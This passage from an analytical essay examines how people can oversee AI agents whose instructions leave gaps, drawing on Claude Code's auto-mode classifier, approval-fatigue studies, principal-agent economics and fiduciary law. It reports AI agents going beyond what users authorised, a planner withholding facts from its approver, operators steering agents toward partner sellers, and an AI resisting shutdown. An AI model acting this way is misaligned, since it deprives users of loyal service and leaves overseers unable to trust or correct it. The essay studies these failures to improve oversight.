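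Software could also prompt the reader to look for the assumptions behind a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge AI plans for writing tasks together with the resulting drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

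The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed results, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the people who were given no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions group was the least accurate. The model also reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors, so one of the analyses may have coded the answers backwards. As published, the results aren't good evidence that such questions help, although asking "which accounts does this plan assume are closed?" still seems sensible.

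### Who decides when to ask?

The developer could instead keep the plan short and tell the executor to come back when it meets something the plan doesn't cover. But the executor has to decide whether the plan covers what it has found. On finding the administrator's password, it may conclude that "delete them" covers any login that works. If she adds "ask if you are unsure", it has to decide whether it is unsure. Any further instruction of this kind would also require a judgement, so the executor would still have discretion over when to ask.

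The instructions can still help. If the executor recognises 60% of the gaps and the added instruction makes it ask about half of the rest, it will ask about 80% in total. The remaining gaps will mostly be ones where it is confident and wrong, and an instruction about uncertainty doesn't affect those. Ji and colleagues also found that agents often guess even when the uncertainty is obvious.

Another component could decide when to consult a person. In the design in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent sends its request for review to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates several agents and decides whether to pass the request on to a person. This could filter out pointless questions, but a question reaches the person only if both the agent and the orchestrator decide it should.

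Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check the agent's actions, whether or not the agent asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Some routine actions, such as edits inside the project, skip this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

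Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. So a separate model built for the purpose also struggles to tell whether someone's words cover an action.

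### Triggers that need no judgement by the executor

The regress ends if something other than the executor's judgement makes it stop. There are several ways to arrange this:

- **A count or a clock.** The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires a review of the results after 10 tool calls or five minutes of execution, and users can change these thresholds.
- **A spending limit.** The executor can't pay for anything more until a person raises the limit.
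- **A class of action.** *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each of several classes, including money transfers, deletions, permission changes and the handling of credentials.
- **Repeated refusals.** If the auto mode classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user.

Check-ins triggered by a count of actions or by a clock stop the executor at arbitrary moments. With a check after every ten actions, the executor takes four or five more actions, on average, between a mistake and the next check. That may be soon enough to correct a bad definition of "closed", but it is too late for orders that nobody can recover. The trigger also doesn't determine who reviews the work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, the agent reviews its own work, so the clock determines when the review happens,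 but the agent still decides what counts as a problem.

A spending limit works well when the harm can be measured in money, but it wouldn't stop the system from deleting the orders, because that costs nothing. The limit also has to cap total spending, not just each purchase.

Triggers based on a class of action can stop the executor before it does harm, but somebody has to define the class. If the developer requires confirmation only for deletions, the executor can still switch off the rule that protects the orders without asking, because that deletes nothing by itself. If she requires confirmation for every change to the database, she will catch it, but she will also have to answer dozens of other requests.

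### Approval fatigue

People soon stop reading such requests carefully, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. It reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

During a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

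Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fewer prompts might not help much. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier. Developers are probably more careful with their own databases, but they would have to reject such commands about three times as often as the testers did to catch even half of them.

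Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Among active users of the command-line version, 48% have created rules that allow any shell command or are nearly as broad.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about permission requests. How closely practitioners examined a request depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool shouldn't stop asking just because someone has quickly approved 20 requests. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that people wrote in advance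 blocked fewer of these actions than reviewing each action did.

A check-in prevents a mistake only if the executor asks and the approver then spots the problem. If the executor asks before every action, the approver has a chance to catch every mistake, but at the testers' rate would catch only 13.6% of them. Suppose another executor asks about just 40% of the choices it would get wrong, but asks rarely and explains the problem clearly, so the developer answers well 80% of the time. Its check-ins prevent 32% of mistakes (40% × 80%). These two figures are invented, but an executor with good judgement about when to ask could easily be safer than one that asks about everything. This gives the critic some support, because the better arrangement relies on the executor's judgement.

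### Why a well-meaning approver may decide little

Even a careful approver may have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who can overrule her subordinate has formal authority. If she knows much less than he does about the options, she will usually accept his proposal, and he then has real authority.

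In their model, the principal learns what every option is worth to her with probability E, and the agent learns what they are worth to both parties with probability e. The principal gains B from her favourite option and, on average, αB from the agent's favourite, where α measures how well their interests match. If she is informed, she chooses for herself. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal. If neither is, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

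EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the developer understands the options in 10% of cases and the planner in 90%, with α = 0.6 and B = 100. She makes the real choice in 10% of cases and the planner makes it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Her expected gain is 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. If she rejected every proposal she hadn't investigated, she would gain only 10 on average. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational, even though it leaves most decisions to the planner.

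The developer could study the options more closely. Each unit of E adds (1 − αe)B to her expected gain, so raising E from 10% to 20% would add 4.6. If the planner's interests were closer to hers, with α = 0.9, it would add only 1.9. So the more she trusts the planner, the less reason she has to check its proposals. Her time is also limited, and Aghion and Tirole show that an overloaded principal loses effective control. More check-ins give her formal authority over more decisions, but they can reduce her real authority over each one.

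The model also predicts when a subordinate will keep information from his boss. Suppose he gains b from his own favourite option and βb on average from hers. He is better off leaving her poorly informed whenever β is less than e, the probability that he is informed himself. A planner that is informed 90% of the time would withhold information unless the approver's choice gave it, on average, at least 90% of what its own choice would. This assumes that the planner has interests of its own, which may not be true of a language model. If it does, it has a reason not to mention that 300 of the closed accounts have orders attached.

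An uninformed approver can sometimes still exercise control, however. Aghion and Tirole note that their result depends on the principal preferring any proposal the agent would make to doing nothing. If one possible proposal would harm her, and the agent can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled it out. The developer could refuse to approve the deletions until she sees a count of attached orders directly from the database. She can do this without knowing how to clear out the accounts, as long as she knows which harm to ask about.

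When mistakes are reversible, she can also let the executor act first and overrule it later. In Aghion and Tirole's version, reversing a project causes some loss, so the principal steps in only when leaving it alone would cause a larger one. Overruling later leaves her fewer decisions to make beforehand, and it works much better for a backup saved in the wrong place than for deleted orders.

### Checking the whole policy

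David Dalrymple proposed checking much more than a plan. His *open agency architecture* shares its name with Drexler's proposal but relies on mathematical proof. People check a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the system will do in every situation it might meet. In outline, it works like this:

1. People build a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, in terms that human experts understand.
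2. They write a *specification*, a precise statement of what must not happen and what minimum of good outcomes there must be.
3. A capable AI system searches for a policy that achieves the goal in the world model.
4. Software checks a proof that the policy meets the specification in that model. People use the policy only if it passes.

Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, the world model is a set M of possible models, each with its own probabilities. A policy π passes if the specification φ holds with high enough probability in every one of them:

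P(φ | m, π) ≥ 1 − ε, for every m in M

Here ε is the small risk people are willing to accept. The policy must pass in the least favourable model, so it can't pass by relying on an optimistic guess about the world.

For the database, the world model might describe accounts, orders and what happens when the executor deletes something. The specification might be that no order disappears and no open account is deleted. The policy "delete a closed account only if it has no orders, and otherwise skip it" meets this specification, and the proof covers every combination of accounts and orders, so the developer doesn't have to read them one by one. The executor has nothing left to decide within the model, because the policy specifies what to do in every situation the model includes. If the proof is correct, nobody has to trust the system that found the policy either.

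Let S be the set of courses of action that meet the specification. The proof shows that, if one of the models in M is accurate, the policy stays inside S, apart from the accepted risk. The developer also needs S to lie inside A, the set she would accept. Her specification doesn't mention accounts that a colleague still uses, so a policy that deletes them can still meet it. The world model could leave out a nightly job that removes orders older than a year. If the policy copies the orders and lets the job run before restoring them, the orders may be lost even though the proof is valid.

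Suppose the proof allows a 0.1% risk, and there is a 5% chance that the world model omits something important and a 5% chance that the specification does. The total risk could then be as high as 10.1%, nearly all of it from the world model and the specification, which the proof doesn't cover. A powerful search makes this worse because it may find a policy that passes only because of such an omission. One commenter on the proposal raised this concern and added that finding a suitable policy might itself amount to building and aligning a general AI system.

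Dalrymple hopes to rule out the worst outcomes with a fairly small set of understandable conditions, much as laws do, rather than specify everything people value. He also hopes that a world model can be accurate enough to make the proof meaningful. He presented both ideas as hypotheses in an early draft. By March 2024, he considered the draft largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his later programme at the British research agency ARIA. He still regards that programme as an open agency architecture.

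This approach is most realistic when the work is narrow and its rules are known, as they are for parts of a database. For a task such as running a company, people would have to agree on a formal description of customers, employees and competitors before they could prove anything useful. Somebody would also have to approve the specification, and people are bad at judging formal statements, even those only a few hundred lines long.

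## How does the law govern discretion that instructions cannot settle?

People who hire others also can't specify every choice in advance or watch every action. The common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, has dealt with this problem for centuries. It mostly leaves the open choices to the person doing the work, but imposes duties on that person that a court can enforce afterwards.

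In law, an *agent* is a person or company that agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does for a client. A *trustee* holds property for other people, called beneficiaries. The legal scholar Frankel explains in *Fiduciary duties* that trustees usually have far more power than agents because beneficiaries can't control how trustees do their work. Agents and trustees are both *fiduciaries*, meaning they must use their power for somebody else's benefit.

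The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules about agents. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its restatements aren't statutes, but American courts often rely on them.

### What an agent may do

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* to take an action if, at that moment, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it, given what the principal has communicated. An agent who knows that the principal would object therefore lacks actual authority, even if the words of the instruction allow the action, and so does an agent whose belief is only wishful thinking.

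Section 2.02, reproduced by the free textbook site OpenCasebook, extends this authority to acts that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In the site's example, a mechanic who agrees to repair someone's brakes doesn't need permission to use a half-inch socket. But the customer's request surely doesn't authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

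Nothing in the instruction "repair the brakes" forbids a laboratory, so an agent can exceed its authority without breaking an instruction. The legal test removes from C(P), the set of compliant completions, any that a reasonable agent would know are outside A, the set of courses of action the principal would accept. It can't remove those that only the principal knows she would reject.

Incidental authority can also commit a principal to something she never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners whose roofers ordered, opened and installed packages of shingles. The manufacturer had printed contract terms on the packaging, and the court held that those terms bound the homeowners because buying and opening the shingles was part of the job they had given the roofers.

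An agent's authority can end without any new instruction. Suppose an owner who is moving abroad for a job gives an agent written power to sell her house. If the agent hears that the job has fallen through, he should probably conclude that she no longer wants to sell, and under section 3.09 his authority then ends.

An agent can sometimes bind the principal without actual authority. Suppose the owner tells buyers that the agent is handling the sale, but privately tells the agent to accept no less than $400,000. A buyer who doesn't know about this limit may reasonably believe that the agent can accept $390,000. The agent then has *apparent authority*, and the sale may bind the owner, who would then have a claim against the agent.

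### Obedience, care and loyalty

An agent owes several duties, which apply to different kinds of failure:

| Duty | What it requires | A breach when selling a house |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions | Accepting less than the owner's minimum price |
| Care | Act as a reasonable person would in the circumstances | Never checking what similar houses sell for |
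| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit | Taking money from a buyer in return for a lower price |

The duty of obedience is of little help where the instructions don't cover a decision. The duties of care and loyalty still apply. Care concerns how well the agent chooses, and loyalty concerns whose interests the choice serves, so an agent can fulfil either duty while breaching the other.

*An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) explains that the standard of care is objective, so an agent can't defend a foolish sale by proving that he did his best. If he has relevant special skills, the court compares him with a reasonable person who has those skills.

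Section 8.01 of the Restatement sets out the general duty of loyalty, and the sections after it apply that duty to common conflicts of interest. Under them, an agent must not take benefits from third parties in connection with the principal's business, deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

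The principal can consent to any of these, but section 8.06 sets conditions. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she already knows it or has said that she doesn't want to. Her consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

Loyalty also affects how an agent should read instructions. Under another part of section 2.02, whether a reading is reasonable depends partly on the agent's fiduciary duty. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of this restatement, has argued that the fiduciary character of agency should guide how agents interpret instructions. If the owner says "sell at a fair price" and the agent knows that she means the market price, he can't pick a lower price on the ground that it would be fair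 to a poor buyer.

In a 1988 article quoted in Smith and Lee's *Fiduciary Discretion* (2014), DeMott also noted that the fiduciary constraint doesn't apply to what a person does if the relationship gives them no discretion. For example, someone who only has to hand over a deed on a fixed date must be obedient, but makes few decisions that a duty of loyalty could govern.

### Why courts judge the choices afterwards

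Sitkoff begins with what economists call an agency problem. A principal relies on someone whose choices affect her and are hard to observe, and who may be tempted to put his own interests first. Sitkoff considers several ways to prevent this and finds each inadequate.

More detailed instructions fail because they have gaps, as plans do, and because the principal often wants the agent to use their own expertise. Close monitoring fails when she lacks the skill to judge the work. Results are also poor evidence of how well the agent worked. If a house doesn't sell, the owner can seldom tell whether the agent was lazy, the price was too high or the market was weak.

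Payment by results helps only partly. In Sitkoff's example, an agent selling a house on a 5% commission could raise the price by $1,000 with extra effort worth $100. The effort would benefit the owner and the agent together, but the agent doesn't make it because he would earn only another $50. He would have the right incentive if he owned the house, but then the owner would have to sell it to him and trust him about the price.

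The law could also restrict what agents and trustees can do, much as a database can reject a login. Legal scholars call this *disempowerment*. It protects the principal but also blocks actions that would help her. According to Sitkoff, whom Smith and Lee quote, modern law tends to leave the power in place and impose fiduciary duties on its use.

The duties of loyalty and care have to be general because they govern cases nobody foresaw. Sitkoff describes them as open standards that let a court complete the parties' contract after the event. The court asks whether the agent acted as the parties would have agreed if they had anticipated what happened, so the parties can write down less in advance.

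An open standard takes a lot of work to apply, because somebody has to examine all the circumstances, and it makes the outcome harder to predict. Courts and legislatures reduce this work by adding specific rules for situations that keep coming up. For example, trustees must keep trust property separate from their own and keep adequate records. A beneficiary whose trustee kept no accounts can rely on the record-keeping rule instead of arguing about what a prudent trustee would have done.

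Specific rules alone would show a dishonest trustee what he could get away with. The general duties also apply, so a trustee who invents a trick that no rule covers can still lose in court. A long plan without any general duty provides no such protection.

Frankel explains why principals need this protection before they will delegate. In her example, someone could gain $5 by entrusting $100 to a fiduciary. If there is a 50% chance of embezzlement, the expected loss is $50, far more than the gain. By the same arithmetic, the arrangement is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the money is below 5%. Fiduciary duties are meant to reduce the risk and the amount of checking enough that people will use such services.

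### An agent who sells the house to his sister

Suppose an owner's only instruction to an agent is to sell the house at a fair price, and valuers would call anything between $380,000 and $420,000 fair. The agent doesn't advertise the house. He sells it to his sister for $385,000 without telling the owner who the buyer is, and she pays him $10,000 for arranging the sale.

The agent followed his instruction by selling the house at a fair price. If obedience were his only duty, the owner would have no complaint.

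But he probably had no actual authority for the sale, because a reasonable agent would expect the owner to object to a secret sale to the agent's own sister. The sister knew about the secrecy, so she could hardly claim that she reasonably believed he had authority. His failure to advertise may also breach his duty of care, whoever the buyer was.

The owner's strongest claim is that the agent was disloyal. He breached section 8.02 by taking the $10,000, whatever the house was worth. If he negotiated for his sister, he also breached section 8.03, and if he told his sister that the owner was in a hurry, he misused confidential information. The case would be harder if his sister had paid him nothing and negotiated for herself. Section 8.03 doesn't mention relatives, so the owner would probably have to rely on the agent's general duty to act for her benefit.

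The agent could have avoided most of this by telling the owner that the buyer was his sister, that she was paying him, and that he hadn't advertised. If the owner had then agreed, and the agent had dealt fairly with the owner, the sale would not have been disloyal. An original instruction to "sell to anyone you like" would probably not be enough, because few owners would expect it to cover a secret payment from the agent's sister.

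The owner may find it hard to prove a loss. If she can show that another buyer would have paid $400,000, she can claim $15,000 in damages. But the agent never advertised, so there may be no such buyer to call as a witness, and $385,000 is within the fair range. If damages were her only remedy, she might get nothing while the agent kept the $10,000.

She can therefore choose *disgorgement* instead, which makes the agent surrender his profit whether or not she lost anything. Sitkoff argues that this gives the agent a reason to disclose the opportunity beforehand. Suppose the sister lives next door and would pay up to $430,000 for this house. An agent who can't keep a secret profit may as well tell the owner, who can then bargain with the sister for part of that extra value.

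Strict rules about conflicts of interest also mean that the court doesn't have to determine the agent's motives. The owner only has to prove that he took the $10,000 without her informed consent, not that it influenced him.

### Is loyalty only a missing contract term?

Legal scholars largely agree that courts fill gaps in this way, but disagree about how to explain the practice. Easterbrook and Fischel, in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), regard a fiduciary relationship as a contract in which specifying and monitoring the agent's actions is unusually expensive. The duty of loyalty replaces the detailed terms the parties would have written if bargaining had cost nothing. In this view, fiduciary duties "have no moral footing", and terms the parties actually agreed always prevail over terms a court would imply.

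They argue mainly that judges can't make principals richer by demanding that agents be selfless, because agents can charge more for accepting heavier duties or stop offering the service. If an extra duty would cost a house agent $2,000 in precautions and save the owner an average of $500, the agent would raise his fee, and both would prefer to do without the duty. This is a good argument against duties that cost more than they are worth. But it doesn't show that the worthwhile duties have no moral basis, since a promise can be both a good bargain and morally binding.

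Judges have often described fiduciary duties in moral terms. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), Judge Cardozo held fiduciaries to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", a standard stricter than the morals of the marketplace. Easterbrook and Fischel reply that how judges talk about these duties is separate from their own question, which is when the duties arise and what form they take.

In a 1983 article, Frankel argues that fiduciary relationships deserve their own body of law and that fiduciary law is not just a branch of contract law. Her reason is that each party to an ordinary contract has to look after its own interests, whereas a fiduciary relationship is designed to serve the needs of only one party. That party, whom she calls the entrustor, depends on the other for the service.

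The difference matters when a fiduciary asks to be released from a duty. Frankel accepts, in *Fiduciary Duties as Default Rules* (1995), that entrustors can waive most of these duties. But a person who relies on an adviser is in a weak position to bargain with him about whether she may keep relying on him. So the fiduciary must first make clear that she has to look after herself on this matter. He must then give her the information she needs to decide independently, especially if he learned it while working for her. In Frankel's view, the parties can't agree to skip this procedure.

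Sitkoff shares much of Easterbrook and Fischel's economic approach, but says they were wrong to claim that people can change every rule of trust law by contract. In *McNeil v. McNeil*, a 2002 Delaware case, a trust document barred courts from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The court reviewed them anyway, because a trust with no enforceable obligation would really be a gift to the trustees.

Sitkoff gives two economic reasons for such compulsory rules. The rules protect principals from giving up what a fully informed person would hardly ever give up, and they let outsiders know what kind of relationship they are dealing with. Fewer rules are compulsory for business entities created by a public filing, partly because the people involved are more likely to be well informed.

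Suppose the owner had signed a clause that let the agent sell to anyone on any terms and waived all claims against him. Easterbrook and Fischel's principle suggests that a court should enforce it. Frankel would first ask whether the owner had the relevant facts and understood that she would have to protect her own interests. Under Sitkoff's account, the clause couldn't excuse bad faith even if she did. The conditions in section 8.06 fit Frankel's and Sitkoff's views better. Easterbrook and Fischel's contractual theory explains quite well how courts fill gaps the parties left, but it explains less well why some protections survive a clause meant to remove them.

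### How much should a court second-guess?

Smith and Lee focus more on the choices that remain after all these duties apply. They picture everything a person could do as a large circle. Statutes and other regulations exclude some of it, the contract excludes more, and the duty of loyalty excludes certain self-interested actions that wrong the beneficiary. The fiduciary's discretion is what remains in the middle, and the parties wanted him to have it.

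Courts should therefore respect a choice the agent makes within this remaining discretion, even if the beneficiary or the judge can later see a better one. If the agent sells the house to a stranger for $400,000 in March and prices rise sharply in June, he hasn't breached his duty just because waiting would have brought a higher price. If courts punished every choice that turned out badly, agents would have very little real discretion and would probably become too cautious to be useful.

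This is in slight tension with Sitkoff's description, in which the principal may later examine whether an action was in her best interests. The two accounts are compatible if the court considers only what the agent could have known at the time and allows for several acceptable answers. The number of acceptable answers still depends on the judge.

Smith and Lee observe that courts often settle what instructions leave open by looking at industry customs and social norms, and they defend the practice. In the house example, a court might ask how long agents normally advertise and whether they normally tell an owner that the buyer is a relative. This works well for established trades, but a new kind of work may have no customs for a court to consult.

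### Terms that nobody wrote

Customs also guide agents' behavior long before anybody goes to court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with a worker paid for every box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, and there were none when she took the job, but if one later appears in her path, she walks around it.

She does so because her contract has *implied terms* as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, get a bad reputation, feel guilty or have to pay for it. She can work this out without asking because she and her employer live under the same laws and customs. The employer knows she can, so he is willing to hire her under a contract he knows is incomplete.

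Implied terms also protect the worker. If the employer locks her out of the room, she can expect a court or a colleague to agree that she needn't finish the job.

No simple rule such as "avoid damage" could replace this shared understanding. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or those people might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Because the right action depends on the community and the occasion, the worker needs to know how the people around her would judge the case.

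Gaps in human contracts are less dangerous than they look. The owner of a press or a house may keep the formal right to decide whatever a contract omits, but she can usually leave the decision to someone else because that person already knows most of what she would object to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need support from norms outside their stated goals. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find that current computer science lacks duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest.

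### What loyalty does not cure

A loyal and careful agent can still misjudge what the owner wants. Suppose the agent advertises the house, has no conflict of interest and sells it for $415,000 to a builder, who knocks it down. The owner grew up there and would rather have sold it to a family for $380,000, but she never said so and the agent had no reason to suspect it. He had actual authority and breached no duty, so she bears the loss.

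Loyalty also doesn't make an agent competent. The duty of care lets the owner claim damages from a careless agent, but it can't give him the knowledge he lacked, and he may be unable to pay. The owner may not even realise that he did badly. Frankel notes that a lawyer can perform brilliantly and lose the case, and that a faulty will may go undiscovered for years.

Disloyalty that nobody detects is a harder problem, because all these remedies depend on someone finding out. Let G be the agent's secret profit, p the probability that the owner discovers it, and D what he must then pay. On average, he gains

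G − pD

If he only has to surrender the profit, D equals G and his average gain is (1 − p)G, which is above zero unless he is certain to be caught. With a profit of $10,000 and a 25% chance of discovery, he gains $7,500 on average. To make the disloyalty unrewarding, D must be at least G/p, or $40,000, which means he would have to surrender the $10,000 and pay another $30,000.

Sitkoff acknowledges the problem and notes that modern law allows punitive damages for especially bad breaches. These can help when discovery is fairly likely. But if the owner had only a 1% chance of finding out about the sister, the payment would have to be $1 million, which few house agents could pay.

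## Can a duty of loyalty work for an AI executor?

A large enough penalty might have deterred the house agent who sold to his sister, but it would not deter the executor in the database example, which owns nothing and has no career to protect. Lawmakers and courts could instead impose the duty of loyalty on the people and firms behind the system, who do have something to lose. Engineers could also build loyalty into the system, as a standard it applies when its instructions don't cover a situation. These proposals are compatible, since a firm that users can sue for disloyalty has a reason to build a loyal system, but they fail in different ways.

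### What the threat of a penalty can't do

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which is much vaguer than the developer's plan. The user hasn't said which site to use, what kinds of transactions to make or which customers to pursue. Kolt suggests two ways to govern such discretion. One is a general duty of loyalty, which would expose conflicts of interest and spare the user from writing a prohibition for every case. The other is to train systems to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

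Kolt asks whether the methods that keep human agents loyal would work on software, and he doubts that any of the three main ones would. He doesn't claim that agency law already applies to AI systems. Under the American restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent.

The first is incentives, such as a share of the profits. By default, an AI system doesn't value money. Engineers could perhaps train it to, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. An executor that wanted to keep its earnings would have a reason to overcharge. One that valued its freedom might respond to the threat of losing it, but would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

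AI executors are difficult to monitor because they work fast and on a large scale, and people often use them for work they can't easily judge. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults, and if they lead people to trust the executor more, a failure could do more damage.

Enforcing a duty of loyalty means dismissal, legal penalties or a bad reputation for an executor that breaches it. Dismissing an AI system is costly once a business depends on it, and may achieve little because the replacement could be another copy of the same model with the same fault.

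Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas incentives are designed to fix motivation. Nobody gained anything when the reckless executor deleted the orders, so its fault was carelessness, which the duty of care covers. Suppose an executor that complies with its plans still does something unacceptable in 10% of runs, and nine in ten of those failures are blunders. A perfectly effective duty of loyalty would prevent only the rest, reducing the rate to 9%.

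### Putting the duty on firms

Kolt's doubts are mostly about penalizing the software. Firms do respond to penalties, and the conflict of interest is often theirs. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for, within her limit, and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

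Such deals are plausible. In a later article, Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, a shopping service that takes a 20% commission on the sales it brings in, though a commission doesn't prove that a service steers its users.

The same article defends the existing safeguards at online shops and banks. In one example, an agent tries to buy a rare book whose price has reached $24 million because two pricing programs kept outbidding each other, and the card company declines the payment. This protects the user better than a right to sue an agent with no money to repay her. But the same check wouldn't stop the $450 purchase, which is within her limit and from a genuine seller. A bank can reverse a bad purchase only if she knows there is something to dispute.

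A coding tool could have a similar conflict. Suppose the company that runs the developer's tool also sells online storage, and the executor has a hidden instruction to prefer that storage for backups. The plan's only instruction about backups is "back them up", so the executor can follow every step and still choose the company's storage, which her employer would have to pay for.

Deterrence may work better against a firm than against a single dishonest agent. Suppose a firm earns an extra $10 on each of 100,000 steered purchases, and an auditor examines one purchase in 10,000. The auditor is almost certain to examine at least one steered purchase, whereas a human agent who cheated once would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being examined. If the auditor recognises the steering and can trace the rest, making the firm surrender the $1 million would remove nearly all the expected profit, and a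 large firm could pay it. But the auditor needs a log that includes the cheaper offers, and the log would not include them if the firm designed the agent to look only at its partners' shops.

### Who would be liable, and for what?

Several parties may have contributed to a bad outcome, including the model's maker, the *operator* that offers it as a product, and the user. Kolt warns against simply applying the rule that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she has, because operators could then avoid liability by controlling their systems less. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

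This is sensible, but it may not narrow the list much. In the database example, the model's maker could have trained it to stop at a blocked deletion, the operator could have made the tool require confirmation, and the developer's employer could have kept the administrator's password out of the project.

Under the restatement, principals are liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its actual authority or that they later approve. They are also liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt thinks a similar negligence rule could apply to firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, and he questions whether that limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. Under that limit, a firm could argue that nobody foresaw the particular route its executor took.

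He also sees a problem with the standard of care. The law expects more of an agent with special skills, so it might expect more of an AI agent built for, say, tax work than of a general one. Large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with less money and weaker safety work.

These rules mainly concern carelessness. Riedl and Desai treat liability for a disloyal system as unresolved. That liability might extend to any company that trained or deployed the system.

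Two cases have dealt with related problems, though neither was about whether a system had been loyal to its own user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had promised a customer a price that the airline didn't want to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl expect other companies to try this argument if the law treats software as an independent agent. In March 2026, a US court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser shopped on Amazon for users while concealing that an AI agent was doing it. That case was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute.

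The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 comes closer. It requires companies that act as intermediaries for people's personal data to serve those people's best interests. They may use the data only to provide the intermediary service, and can't make its price depend on how much a customer uses their other services. The Act doesn't apply to AI agents in general, but a similar rule for them would cover the storage example. In the United States, federal and state bills of 2021 and 2022 also proposed fiduciary duties for companies that hold personal data.

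### Building loyalty into the system

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, connect the two proposals. They write for people and companies that owe fiduciary duties, such as investment advisers, and that serve clients through software. The operator still owes the duty, and the system has to uphold it. Their procedure for designing or auditing such a system runs as follows:

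1. Define the context in which the system will work.
2. Identify its principals.
3. Assess what is in the principals' best interests.
4. If there are several principals, combine their interests.
5. Make the system loyal, by aligning it with those interests.
6. Make it careful, by following the best practices of the field.

The first two steps are mostly legal and come before any technical design. For the coding tool, they help avoid the easy mistake of designing a system only to please the developer who types the requests. The principal is the company, because it owns the accounts.

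Benthall and Shekman call the law's specific rules for a particular field *subsidiary duties*, and sort them by the general duty they support. Here are some of their examples:

| Field | Rules that support loyalty | Rules that support care |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Incur only reasonable costs | Keep trust property separate; invest prudently |
| Legal representation | Avoid conflicts of interest | Protect the client's confidences |
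| AI assistants (proposed) | Avoid conflicts of interest; make objectives transparent | Point out possible conflicts; ask the user for input when needed |

The rules can change while the duty stays the same. In 1830, an American court expected a prudent trustee to prefer regular income to speculation. The modern rule, based on portfolio theory, is to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. A rule for coding agents might likewise begin as "make a backup before deleting" and later become "make a backup and test restoring it before deleting".

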